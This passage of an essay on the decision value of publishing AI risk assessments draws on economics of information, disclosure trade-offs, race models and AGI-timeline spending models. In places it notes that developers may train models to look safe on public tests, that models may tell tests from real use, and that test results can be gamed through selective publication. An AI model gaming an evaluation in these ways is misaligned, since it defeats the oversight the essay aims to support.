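Research papers tend to have the opposite emphasis. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify 15,995 research documents and found that about 88% described the evaluation method, only about 30% gave the programme's cost, and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. The model may have misclassified some documents, but a few errors would not explain differences this large.

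### Judging how much bigger one effect is than another

Officials prefer large effects, but they are poor at judging how much more a larger effect is worth. Toma and Bell tested this with senior employees of 22 US federal agencies. Each employee saw six imaginary programmes, which differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only an intermediate one. Employees then gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each programme from their department's budget.

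Toma and Bell combined the three features into one measure of impact. They calculated the elasticity of the officials' valuations, meaning the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. If officials valued a programme in proportion to its impact, the elasticity would be 1, but it was 0.33. At that rate, officials would value a programme with twice the impact only about 26% more, because 2 to the power of 0.33 is about 1.26.

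Some of this could reflect what officials really want. For instance, an official might gain credit for launching a programme whether it helps a thousand people or ten thousand. To find out whether difficulty was also to blame, the researchers tried two ways of making the comparison easier:

- **Showing two similar programmes side by side** raised the elasticity by 0.26, to 0.59.
- **An impact calculator**, which converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, raised it by 0.20, to 0.53.

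Officials' valuations changed even though neither aid included guidance on what to value and the calculator used only numbers already on the page. At least part of the problem, then, was that the sums were hard to do in their heads.

The same weakness could distort a decision about AI. Suppose the regulator in the safeguards example learns that a dangerous model would do harm worth 200, not 40. Her action threshold should fall from 0.25 to 0.05. If she responded to the size of the harm with an elasticity of 0.33, she would treat it as about 68 and lower her threshold only to about 0.15. She would then release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous without safeguards, although the expected harm would be 20 and safeguards would cost 10. With the elasticity of 0.59 that Toma and Bell measured for programmes side by side, her threshold would be just under 0.10, and she would correctly choose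 safeguards.

Nobody in the experiment was judging a catastrophe, so it is only an illustration. But an institute could easily copy both aids by showing a new model's results next to those of a familiar one, and by calculating the expected harm for readers as well as giving the probability.

### What carries over to AI

The tax letters were an unusually easy case. They were cheap, they were likely to give the mayor more money to spend, and the mayor could introduce them without a new law. The session also provided a sample letter. Few AI assessments come with anything like this. METR's study of Anthropic reported how fast the company's models were improving, but a legislator who accepted all its findings would still have to decide what law to propose, estimate its cost, and persuade a majority to vote for it. An AI assessment aimed at legislators would therefore probably have a smaller effect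 than the 4-point effect of an invitation.

The results from Brazil may be a better guide where the reader can respond easily. After OpenAI's announcement about Astra, for example, a software company could bring forward a security review it had already planned. A company deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system can also act on a capability evaluation without asking anyone outside the company. The Brazilian results suggest that publishers should look for readers like these, or give other readers a specific action to consider.

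The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no particular policy. It had to satisfy experts nominated by 30 governments, and might not exist if it had made such a recommendation. Spohn and colleagues' results suggest that officials would find such a report more useful if it discussed the cost and practicality of possible responses, which a publisher can do without choosing between them.

AI results are also far more uncertain than the trials the mayors heard about. One of METR's estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If officials are as insensitive to intervals as Vivalt and Coville's online workers were, many will remember the estimate but not the interval. Telling them how few tasks of that length the estimate is based on might work better, although the evidence for this comes from a game in which people bought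 studies.

None of these experiments measured how officials respond to the probability of a single event, such as AI causing a catastrophe by a certain date. Even those that dealt with uncertainty concerned the average effect of a programme that someone could try again, so an official who doubted a result about school meals, for example, could wait for another study.

The mayors also heard one account from a source they trusted, whereas an official who asks when AGI will arrive will find forecasters who disagree by decades. Vivalt and Coville's participants saw two studies with different results, but these were presented as repeat tests of the same programme, not as the conclusions of rival experts. The halo effect suggests that when experts disagree, the more dramatic claim may have an unwarranted advantage. The Michigan State experiment gives some reason for optimism, because strong evidence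 persuaded elected officials even on policies that divide the parties.

The number of decisions also differs. Hjort and colleagues studied more than 1,800 separate governments, so a 4-point effect meant dozens of new policies. Only one regulator may be able to require safeguards for a particular AI model, and the same effect would then mean a 4% chance that publication changes her decision. That chance could still be worth more than all the new tax-letter policies in Brazil if the stakes are high enough, but nobody could confirm this by observing her decision, since she would most likely have made the same choice without the publication.

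An experiment on AI assessments would therefore need many officials who face similar choices, such as state legislators or the people who buy software for public agencies. A researcher could send an assessment to a random half of them and compare what both groups did a year later. If the assessment raised the share who took a given action from 32% to 36%, the study would need roughly 2,200 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Brazil has enough municipalities for such a study, but few AI policies have that many people deciding on them.

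## How releasing an assessment to everyone changes its value

The test in the safeguards example was worth 4 to one regulator, assuming nobody else reacted to its result. When the result is published, other governments, rival developers, investors and attackers also see it, and their reactions can add to the test's value or do enough harm to outweigh it.

### One report, many readers

Once an institute has written a report for one regulator, it can give the same report to a thousand more at almost no extra cost. Suppose the test costs 20 to run and is worth 4 to each of ten countries facing the regulator's decision. No country would pay for the test alone, even though its total value is 40. Markets tend to provide too little of anything whose benefits are shared this way, so governments and charities have a reason to pay for it.

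Publishing an assessment also lets each reader know what the others know. A regulator who hears privately that a model is dangerous can't be sure that other governments have heard the same, and she may hesitate to act alone. If the result is public, they can all refer to it. Open Philanthropy notes that if-then commitments, in which a developer promises certain precautions if its models reach certain capabilities, rely on accurate evaluations. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which all the leading developers would pause some of their work whenever one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability. The scheme can't work if that developer keeps its discovery secret.

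Outsiders can also check a published assessment and use it to hold people accountable. Good Judgment could not have complained that a blog post misrepresented the expert panel's forecasts unless the full report had also been public. If a developer publishes its own estimate of a model's dangers, a legislator can later ask why it released the model anyway.

### Private profit and public value

Information can make one person richer without making society better off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, shows this with an imaginary economy in which everyone owns 200 units of next year's corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 if the other does. People can trade claims to this corn before they know which state will occur. Someone who secretly learns that it will be the first can sell her claims on the second, which she knows will be worthless, and end up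 with 333 units instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so her gain comes entirely from the people she traded with. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have changed immediately and everyone would have kept their 200 units.

Public information becomes valuable when people can use it to change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 more units for either the first state or the second, but not both. With public news, they know which to choose, and the harvest rises. If one person learns the news secretly, her choice doesn't improve, because at the old prices she earns more by growing corn for the state that won't occur and selling her claims to it before anyone finds out.

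An investor who saw METR's study of Anthropic early could have made money by buying shares in chip makers, without making any AI system safer. A software company that reads about a new hacking capability can fix its products, which benefits society as well as the company.

Even accurate public information can do harm by preventing people from insuring against a risk. Suppose an AI system can break into the products of one of two software firms, but nobody knows which firm, and the break-in would cause a loss of 40. The firms can agree to share the loss, so that each loses 20 for certain. If an institute names the vulnerable firm before they agree, the other firm will refuse to share, and the vulnerable firm will lose the full 40. The average loss is still 20, but cautious firms would have preferred a certain loss of 20 to the risk of losing 40. Hirshleifer finds that people in this position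 would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

The conclusion changes if the vulnerable firm can use the news to repair its product for 10. Each firm then loses 5 on average and at most 10, which is better than a guaranteed loss of 20. An institute can also avoid most of the damage to insurance by giving firms time to make their agreements before it publishes.

Hirshleifer also expects people who disagree to spend too much on finding out who is right. In his example, a horse race costs $100 and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society, but several owners each expect to win $90, so they split the cost of the race. People with large bets on when AGI will arrive might likewise pay for more forecasts than the resulting decisions justify.

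### Leaning too heavily on a public signal

A public assessment can also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who all see the same public signal about the truth and each receive a private one. Each person wants to choose an action close to the truth, but also close to what the others choose. A funder, for instance, may want to be right about when AGI will arrive while staying close to what other funders believe.

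The public signal is a better guide to the others' choices than the private one, because everyone has seen it. Let α be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of each private signal, and r the importance of matching the others, between 0 and 1. Each person then gives the public signal a weight of

α / (α + (1 − r)β)

when the weight that would bring them closest to the truth is α/(α + β). They all behave rationally, but any error in the public signal affects everyone's choice in the same direction. Society gains nothing when people match each other in this model, because the rewards for doing so are zero-sum. The expected social loss is therefore the average squared distance from the truth:

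loss = (α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

The table sets β at 1 and r at 0.75.

| Precision of public signal | Weight it should get | Weight it gets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

When people have private information but give a public signal too much weight, an imprecise public signal is worse than none, though a precise one still helps. If they have no private information, a more precise public signal is always better.

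Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the paper's model usually supports openness, though many readers took it as an argument for secrecy. Making the public signal more precise can do harm only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth, and only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each private one. A public signal that is as precise as a private one is always better than none. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its staff and data, would know so much less than a single trader.

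Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Svensson, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the public signal needs to be nearly as good as the private ones if r is close to 1. They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share some errors. A central bank has two sources, one of which contains an error that also affects what everyone else believes. Including that source makes the bank's estimate more accurate but raises the expected loss from 0.35 to 0.39. The result depends on how strongly the shared error affects the source. With the lower value that Svensson considers sensible, including the source reduces the loss to 0.20.

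Most officials have little evidence of their own about the newest AI models, so Morris and Shin's warning hardly applies to them. It applies better to specialists who have tested the models themselves but defer to a famous forecast. Shared errors are a more general problem in AI, because many forecasters use METR's time horizons. If a reader has already seen METR's chart, a new forecast based on those time horizons adds less information than it seems to.

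The model also assumes that agreement has no value to society. But regulators who agree on a safety standard can save developers the cost of meeting ten different ones, so a public signal that helps them agree may be useful even if it is imprecise. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, analyse a wider class of such situations. They find that people respond more strongly to public information whenever they gain by acting alike, but whether they respond too strongly depends on how much society gains too.

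Readers might also stop looking for their own evidence if they expect someone to publish it. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, suggests that this depends on whether readers are undecided. In the experiment, 156 students in Guatemala and the United States guessed whether a jar held mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each student saw four balls free and could pay to see up to five more.

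When some of the free balls were still to come, students with evenly balanced evidence bought less, while those who already leaned towards one colour bought more. One extra ball could not change these students' guess on its own, but it might when combined with the free ones. A promised METR evaluation could therefore encourage a company to run a small test of its own if it already leans towards buying an AI system.

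### Christiano's case for sharing capability results

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Paul Christiano, 2023) makes the most direct argument that publishing AI capability results is worth the risk. Christiano had supported the creation of the evaluation team that later became METR, and he wrote at the team's request. He argued that publishing evaluations, and even descriptions of how to get the best performance from AI agents, would significantly reduce the risk from powerful AI, although it might also attract investment.

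Christiano argues first that underestimating AI does damage. Developers who think their models are weak will spend too little on protecting them from theft. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster AI progress.

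Christiano gave several reasons for thinking that publishing would do little harm by speeding up AI. People who build AI models already know from experience what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The keenest investors were already spending so fast that they were short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would have less effect. Finally, progress made today uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible.

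He also thought a later day was worth about twice as much, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study. On those figures, recovering half a day later would make up for the lost day. If no time were recovered, society would lose the whole day. If 0.9 days were recovered, society would gain the equivalent of 0.8 days.

This last reason is weaker now than in 2023. Christiano supposed that companies spent billions on models but only millions on agents, and he acknowledged that heavily funded areas give back less time and might even lose time. AI agents now do a substantial part of developers' own research, so they are no longer neglected. His point about outsiders holds up better. Anthropic supplied the data for METR's study, so its staff probably learned much less from it than legislators did.

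### Competitors, attackers and test scores

Rivals can learn from a published result which lines of research work. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked evaluations could point competitors to ideas they would have dismissed. She adds that safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because work that makes a system safer often also makes it more reliable. Christiano replies that rivals would soon have the ideas anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people had independently discovered that a model does better if it writes out its reasoning step by step.

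A developer might also cut corners on safety after learning that a rival is close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled a race in which taking risks helps a developer win but makes an accident more likely. In their model, the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable developer wins. If luck matters most, nobody takes risks and publication makes no difference. In moderately decisive races, secrecy is more dangerous, because a developer may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge is the most dangerous only in highly decisive races.

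Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own. Still, their model shows that the two sides would need to settle how decisive the race is. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, a small lead could grow quickly and make the race more decisive, which would strengthen the case for secrecy.

Attackers can learn from an evaluation too. Testers often need special methods to bring out a dangerous ability, and Thurnherr points out that an attacker could use the same methods. Even a risk estimate alone might persuade someone that a model is worth stealing. But defenders need some of this information, and an evaluator can often share it without revealing the testing methods. OpenAI, for example, announced what Astra could do but restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

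Developers may also train their models to score well on a public test. If the test measures general scientific knowledge, this could speed up the progress that the evaluator wanted to monitor. If it measures safety, this could make models look safe without making them safer. The usual response is to publish the scores and keep the questions private. An evaluator who worries about companies competing for the top score could also report only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The public would still learn what AI can do, but the results wouldn't help a regulator make a decision about a particular model.

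### How much harm publication can justify

The safeguards example shows how to weigh these objections. Suppose that publishing a positive result causes extra harm h, because it helps attackers for instance. The test comes back positive with a probability of 0.24, so the expected extra harm is 0.24h. If the regulator can learn the result only from the publication, she gains 4, and publishing is worthwhile only while

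h < 4 / 0.24 ≈ 16.7

The limit depends on how regulators and attackers respond. If the regulator has only a 30% chance of seeing the result and acting on it, her expected gain is 1.2 and the limit falls to 5. If ten countries each gain 4, the limit rises to about 167. If attackers can exploit the news only when the model really is dangerous, the limit for one regulator is 25, because 16 models in 100 are both dangerous and test positive.

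If the institute can brief her privately, she gets her gain of 4 without publication. Publishing is then justified only if the gains to other readers outweigh the extra harm it causes.

### Full release, partial release and private briefing

Suppose the regulator always gets the full result immediately, and full public release adds 3 in value for software companies and other readers but also adds h in harm. A delayed or redacted version keeps half of that value but causes only a fifth of the harm. A private briefing adds neither. These invented figures show how the best choice changes with h.

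| Extra harm if a positive result is fully released (h) | Full release | Delayed or redacted release | Private briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 40 | −2.6 | 3.6 | 4 |

Full release is best while h is below about 8, and private briefing is best when it is above about 31.

Thurnherr made a similar comparison when she asked what the British and American AI safety institutes (both since renamed) should share with an international network of such institutes. Her framework considers whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

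| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Capability forecasts, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release |
| Do not share with the whole network | Results shared before a model's release, reports of cyberattacks on developers, access to unreleased models |

The same test result moves from the last row to the middle row once the model is released, because a leak would then harm the developer less. Waiting can therefore make information safer to share. Thurnherr bases her ratings on judgment rather than measured risks, and she considers sharing between governments, not publication. But information too dangerous to share within a network of institutes would be at least as dangerous on a public website.

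Delay does the most harm when the decision is urgent. If the regulator has to decide before the model's release, results published afterwards can't help her make that decision. But a hurried result may contain more errors. Morris and Shin describe how Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were disturbing financial markets. An AI evaluator can publish early with less risk if it says clearly how provisional the result is and corrects it later.

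Redaction removes evidence that readers could use to check the conclusion. By Blackwell's result, a redacted report can't be worth more than the full one to any rational reader whose situation is otherwise the same, though it may still be better for society if it helps attackers less. Who makes the cuts matters because a developer might remove embarrassing facts as well as the instructions for misuse that an evaluator might remove. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

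A private briefing informs the decision-maker and reveals little to anyone else. Svensson cites work by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann suggesting that, under certain conditions, giving information to only part of a group avoids the over-reaction in Morris and Shin's model. A government body that can act on a result itself also has less need to publish. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2007), James and Lawler found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger when a central bank can respond directly through its own policy.

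A private briefing gives rivals and other governments no shared reference point, and outsiders can't check its evidence or a later claim that it influenced a decision. It may also leak. If each of ten recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can lead people to prevent the event it warns of, which makes the forecast useful but worsens its accuracy score. Suppose forecasters publish a 40% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year. Hospitals strengthen their defences in response, and no attack comes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01 but might have left the hospitals unprepared.

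Forecasters could try to allow for readers' reactions. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.4 if nobody reacts, and publishing a forecast of p reduces it to 0.4 − 0.6p. A forecast of 40% then reduces the chance to 16%. The only accurate forecast is 25%, because the chance of an attack after readers react to it is also 25%. But publishing that forecast leaves the hospitals in more danger than publishing the inaccurate forecast of 40%.

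Sometimes no single published forecast can be accurate, because the response to it changes the risk. Suppose an official will order new defences if the published chance of an attack is above 25%, and the defences would reduce that chance from 40% to 5%. A forecast above 25% makes the real chance 5%, and a forecast of 25% or less leaves it at 40%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, 40% without the defences and 5% with them. The two numbers must estimate the effect of the defences themselves, without treating the official's decision to order them as evidence about the danger.

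A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. If developers read that a rival will soon have AGI, they may invest more to speed up their own work and bring the date forward. Other forecasters may then take the extra investment as independent evidence that AGI is near. Morris and colleagues describe the same problem for a central bank that watches markets to learn about the economy. The more its announcements shape traders' beliefs, the more the markets reflect the bank's own opinions.

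Capability evaluations are less exposed to this problem, although a published result may influence how developers train the next model.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers have a financial stake in many of the results they publish, and they can often choose which ones the public sees. Suppose a developer runs the regulator's test on half of its models, publishes the negative results and hides the positive ones. If the regulator hears nothing about a model, either the developer didn't test it or the test was positive. The probability that such a model is dangerous is 0.29, which is above her threshold of 0.25, so she should require safeguards.

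| What the developer does | How she treats silence | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Tests half and publishes every result | As no news | 2 |
| Tests half and hides positive results | As a warning | 1 |
| Tests half and hides positive results | As no news | 0 |
| Tests every model and hides positive results | As a positive result | 4 |

If a decision-maker knows that the developer tested every model, hiding bad results does no damage, because she can infer that an unpublished result is bad. Regulators can therefore gain a good deal from knowing which tests a developer has run, even if they can't make it publish the results. Attackers can draw the same conclusion, so withholding only the positive results would not keep them secret.

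A developer can also repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing the regulator's test once. If the developer runs the test five times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is about 67%. A reader who sees only that pass will lower the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.05, but it should be about 0.14. The regulator whose safeguards cost only 5 has a threshold of 0.125, so it would wrongly drop them.

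A developer can sometimes benefit from disclosing danger. OpenAI published its worrying findings about Astra, but customers also learn how capable a model is when its developer announces that it can break into well-protected systems. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every developer understates what its models can do.

Outside evaluators can reduce selective publication by registering their tests in advance and keeping the right to publish whatever they find, but developers may then refuse to cooperate. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law compels them to provide it. A legal right of access would therefore help evaluators publish unwelcome results as well as obtain them, because developers could no longer shut them out in response.

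## Estimating the value before publication

An institute has to decide whether an assessment is worth producing before anyone has reacted to it. If it knows of a decision the assessment could inform, it can model that decision in detail. If it doesn't, it can start from the money its readers control and estimate how much better they would spend it with the assessment. Either way, it should then subtract the value of what readers would have learned anyway and what they lose by waiting for the assessment.

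### What a timeline forecast is worth to a funder

A funder who wants to make AI safer has to decide how fast to spend. Money left unspent until AGI arrives comes too late to help much, but money spent early can't grow or pay for later opportunities. The best spending rate depends on when AGI will arrive, so a model of this decision can be used to estimate the value of a forecast of that date.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built such a model. A single funder starts with $4 billion and controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. The model then works in four steps:

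1. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over the companies that develop AI. The rest earns a return. Spending has diminishing returns, research can go out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.
2. The accumulated research and influence determine how prepared the world would be if AGI arrived that year.
3. Preparedness determines the chance that AGI goes well. The relationship is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the range.
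4. The model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in that year and adds up the results for all years. It discounts later years because some other disaster might make the work useless first.

The total is the discounted probability that AGI goes well, and a computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes it. If the problem is of medium difficulty, the best schedule spends about 30% of the money a year this decade when the median date for AGI is 2030, and about 12% when it is 2040. Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%.

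Two months later, Tristan Cook used the model to estimate the value of information in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (2022). He compared two views of when AGI would arrive. The earlier one had a median of 2027, with half of the probability between 2025 and 2030. The later one, from the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of 2039, with half between 2030 and 2060. Cook found the best spending schedule under each view, then calculated how well it would do if the other view were right.

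He ran a second version for teams and individuals, who have capacity instead of money. Each year they either build capacity, for example by training or hiring, or use it up on work that directly reduces AI risk.

| Version | View that is right | Chance of success with the wrong schedule | Chance of success with the right schedule | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 2027 | 17.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
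| Money | 2039 | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |
| Capacity | 2027 | 11.3% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Capacity | 2039 | 14.8% | 21.7% | 45% |

A funder who wrongly expects AGI early therefore has more to gain from a correction than one who wrongly expects it late. (Cook's opening summary mistakenly states the reverse, but his figures and analysis match the table.) This is probably because a funder who has saved too much can still spend faster, while one who has spent too much can't get the money back. The difference is larger in the capacity version, where Cook thinks early spending sacrifices more growth.

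### From the gain to the expected gain

These percentages show how much a funder gains if she was certain of the wrong view and then switches to the right one. They don't measure a forecast's value before publication, because a funder who is certain expects to learn nothing from it.

To estimate that value from Cook's figures for money, suppose a funder thinks the two views equally likely and can choose only between the two schedules. Her average chance of success is 17.5% with the schedule for 2039 and 17.0% with the schedule for 2027, so she chooses the schedule for 2039. If she could find out which view was right, her average would rise to 19.25%, so perfect information is worth 1.75 percentage points to her. In practice it would be worth no more than that, because she could also choose a compromise between the two schedules.

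| Her probability for the 2027 view | Better schedule without information | Value of knowing which view is right (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2039 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 2039 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2039 | 1.75 |
| 56% | Either | 1.97 |
| 90% | 2027 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 2027 | 0.05 |

Cook concludes that timeline research has the greatest potential for people who are already convinced that AGI is near. That is true if they are wrong, but they think they are almost certainly right, so they would put little value on finding out. An institute that thinks the two views equally likely would estimate that learning the truth is worth 2.25 points to a funder who is 99% sure of 2027, if the funder would accept it. So a publisher who asks readers what an assessment is worth to them will get the lowest estimates from some of the people who need it most.

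Small changes of belief are worth very little in this model. Cook found almost no gain from moving between 40% and 60%. In the simplified version with two schedules, this move crosses the funder's threshold of 56%, so she changes her plan, but she hardly benefits because both plans are about equally good near the threshold. At 60%, the schedule for 2027 gives her 17.9% and the one for 2039 gives her 17.6%.

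A superforecaster at the grantmaking charity Founders Pledge draws a similar conclusion from experience, saying in the discussion of Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that they know of no important institution that could usefully respond to a 65% forecast differently from a 63% one. Slightly more precise forecasts may therefore add little value for funders, even if they improve the forecasters' scores.

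We can roughly estimate the value in money by comparing the funder's gain from information with the gain from a larger budget. In Cook and Corlouer's example, an extra $400 million raised the chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. If money helped as much in Cook's later example, where success was less likely, perfect information would be worth nearly $500 million to the undecided funder. Any real forecast would be worth much less, because it wouldn't settle the question.

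The calculation assumes that the funder controls all the money. A small donor in 2022 faced a different choice, because others were spending much less than even the later view recommended. Cook thought it right to push for faster spending whichever view was correct, so a forecast that distinguished between the two views was worth nothing for that choice.

Cook warns that the results rest on his guesses about the inputs, and he expects smaller gains from schedules designed to do well in many situations. The dates are also from 2022, so a funder today would have to replace both views and might use the expert panel's median of 2050 as one of them. The model also measures only the chance of success. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that the value of the future after humanity avoids an AI takeover may also depend on when AGI arrives.

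A warning shortly before AGI could be worth more than a better long-range forecast. Cook and Corlouer tested what happens if the funder learns the arrival date in advance and can spend quickly. Compared with no warning, six months' warning raised the chance of success by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of the money in that time, and a year's warning raised it by 56% when the funder could spend 20%. These gains assume the warning is correct and last-minute spending works, but they suggest that an institute should value the ability to recognise AGI when it is close.

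### Barrett's method for catastrophic risks

Cook's model shows by how much information improves the chance of a good outcome. To decide how much to spend on the information, a funder would normally put a price on that outcome. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. The usual figures for the value of saving a life may also be unsuitable for disasters on this scale.

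Barrett's method avoids the problem by comparing how much risk each option removes per dollar. Suppose a funder's best option costs c₁ and lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by r₁. After some research, her best option costs c₂ and lowers it by r₂. The most she should have paid for the research is the amount w that makes the two equally cost-effective:

r₁ / c₁ = r₂ / (c₂ + w)

so that

w = c₁ × (r₂ / r₁) − c₂

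Barrett then averages w over the research's possible findings. The harm done by a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so nobody has to assign it a value.

For example, a programme might cost $10 million and lower the probability by 2 in 100,000. Research then reveals another programme that costs the same and lowers it by 3 in 100,000. The formula gives 10 × 3/2 − 10, or $5 million. At that price the funder pays $15 million for a reduction of 3, the same rate as $10 million for a reduction of 2. If there was only a 50% chance that the research would find anything better, she should have paid at most $2.5 million. (These figures are invented.)

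Barrett's example compares two precautions. For $7.5 billion, governments could track asteroids and redirect any that threatened the Earth. For $1.8 trillion, they could store a year's food for everyone, which would also help after a nuclear war or a collision with a dark comet that telescopes had missed. The model drew 10,000 sets of values for the uncertain risks and benefits.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
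|---|---|---|
| More cost-effective on average | Storing food | Tracking asteroids |
| Chance that storing food is really the better option | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Barrett uses the example to argue convincingly for studying several risks together. Including nuclear war reverses the choice and makes the research five times as valuable. An AI risk assessment could likewise be worth more to a funder choosing between AI and pandemics than to one who funds only AI, because it could change how she divides her money between the two as well as which AI projects she supports.

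The dollar figures are much weaker evidence, and Barrett presents them only as an illustration. When the model leaves out nuclear war, food is the better option in about ten of the 10,000 cases. If all the value of the research comes from those cases, they must be worth an average of $400 billion each, so a few more or fewer such cases would change the result substantially. The derivation also replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which generally gives a different number.

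Barrett acknowledges other limits. The formula leaves out budgets, although few funders could spend $1.8 trillion on food. It assumes that the risks stay constant and does not account for how urgent a decision is. It also assumes a single decision-maker, while responsibility for real catastrophes is divided among many governments, companies and charities that have other goals. The method is therefore most useful to a large foundation that already compares risks by how much it can reduce them per dollar.

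Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* also values an asteroid search by the expected value of learning what it finds. It makes two estimates, one assuming that asteroids could plausibly cause human extinction and one assuming that they couldn't. An AI institute could likewise make separate estimates when its readers disagree about the worst case.

### Starting from the budget

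Many assessments inform too many decisions to model separately. Eva Vivalt, who studied how development officials react to good and bad news, sketched a simpler method in the discussion of Abramovitch's essay. She suggested that people who know of private forecasting projects should pool their knowledge and make rough estimates from the budgets involved:

value = money governed by the decisions × share informed by forecasts × improvement in what that money achieves

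Vivalt was confident that she and others could name organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year. She thought the vast majority of interested organisations would do nothing substantive with the forecasts, which is why the second and third factors matter so much.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an institute is considering an assessment for public agencies that spend about $1 billion a year on AI. It isn't sure how much of this spending the assessment would inform, or how much more the agencies would achieve with that part of the money.

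| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money governed | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Share informed | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Improvement | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Value | $50,000 | $1 million | $20 million |

None of the ranges looks unreasonable alone, but the highest total is 400 times the lowest. If the errors in the three guesses are unrelated, the guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. In that case, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure and the quantities follow lognormal distributions, the total has a 90% chance of lying between about $170,000 and $5.9 million. The errors may well be related, though, because an institute that is too optimistic about who will use its work is probably also too optimistic about how much the work will help them.

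This distribution has a mean of about $1.8 million but a median of only $1 million, because a few very high values raise the mean. An assessment that cost $1.5 million would be worth more than that on average, but it would have about a 65% chance of being worth less. A funder who supports many assessments can accept that risk, but an institute that will produce only one may get nothing for its money.

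Abramovitch distrusts any estimate that multiplies a small percentage by a big number, because people are very bad at estimating small percentages. If an institute guesses 1% when the truth is 0.01%, its estimate is 100 times too high, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

Vivalt replied that she is also generally sceptical of such estimates. But she had mentioned 1% as an open question, and it was a share of the money, not a probability. If an organisation uses forecasts only in certain programmes, someone can look up how much those programmes spend.

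Her reply answers the objection for the share informed, at least where organisations keep good records, but not for the improvement, which is also a small percentage and can't be found in a budget. Vivalt is working on a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could help. The share is also harder to look up before publication, since nobody has used the assessment yet. If the money depends on one regulator's decision, the institute has to estimate the probability that she will change it, and Abramovitch's objection applies again. Institutes can guard against this by publishing the range for each factor, so readers can see which guess the total depends on.

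The models described earlier can provide some limits. In Cook's example, perfect information raised the undecided funder's chance of success from 17.5% to at most 19.25%, a relative improvement of 10%. A higher figure would be hard to justify for an ordinary forecast aimed at similar readers. In the Brazilian experiment, inviting mayors to hear about tax letters raised adoption by only about 4 percentage points, which suggests that few readers will act.

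### What readers would have learned anyway

All these methods can overstate an assessment's value by comparing it with having no information. Readers usually have other sources, so the institute should count only the value the assessment adds beyond those sources.

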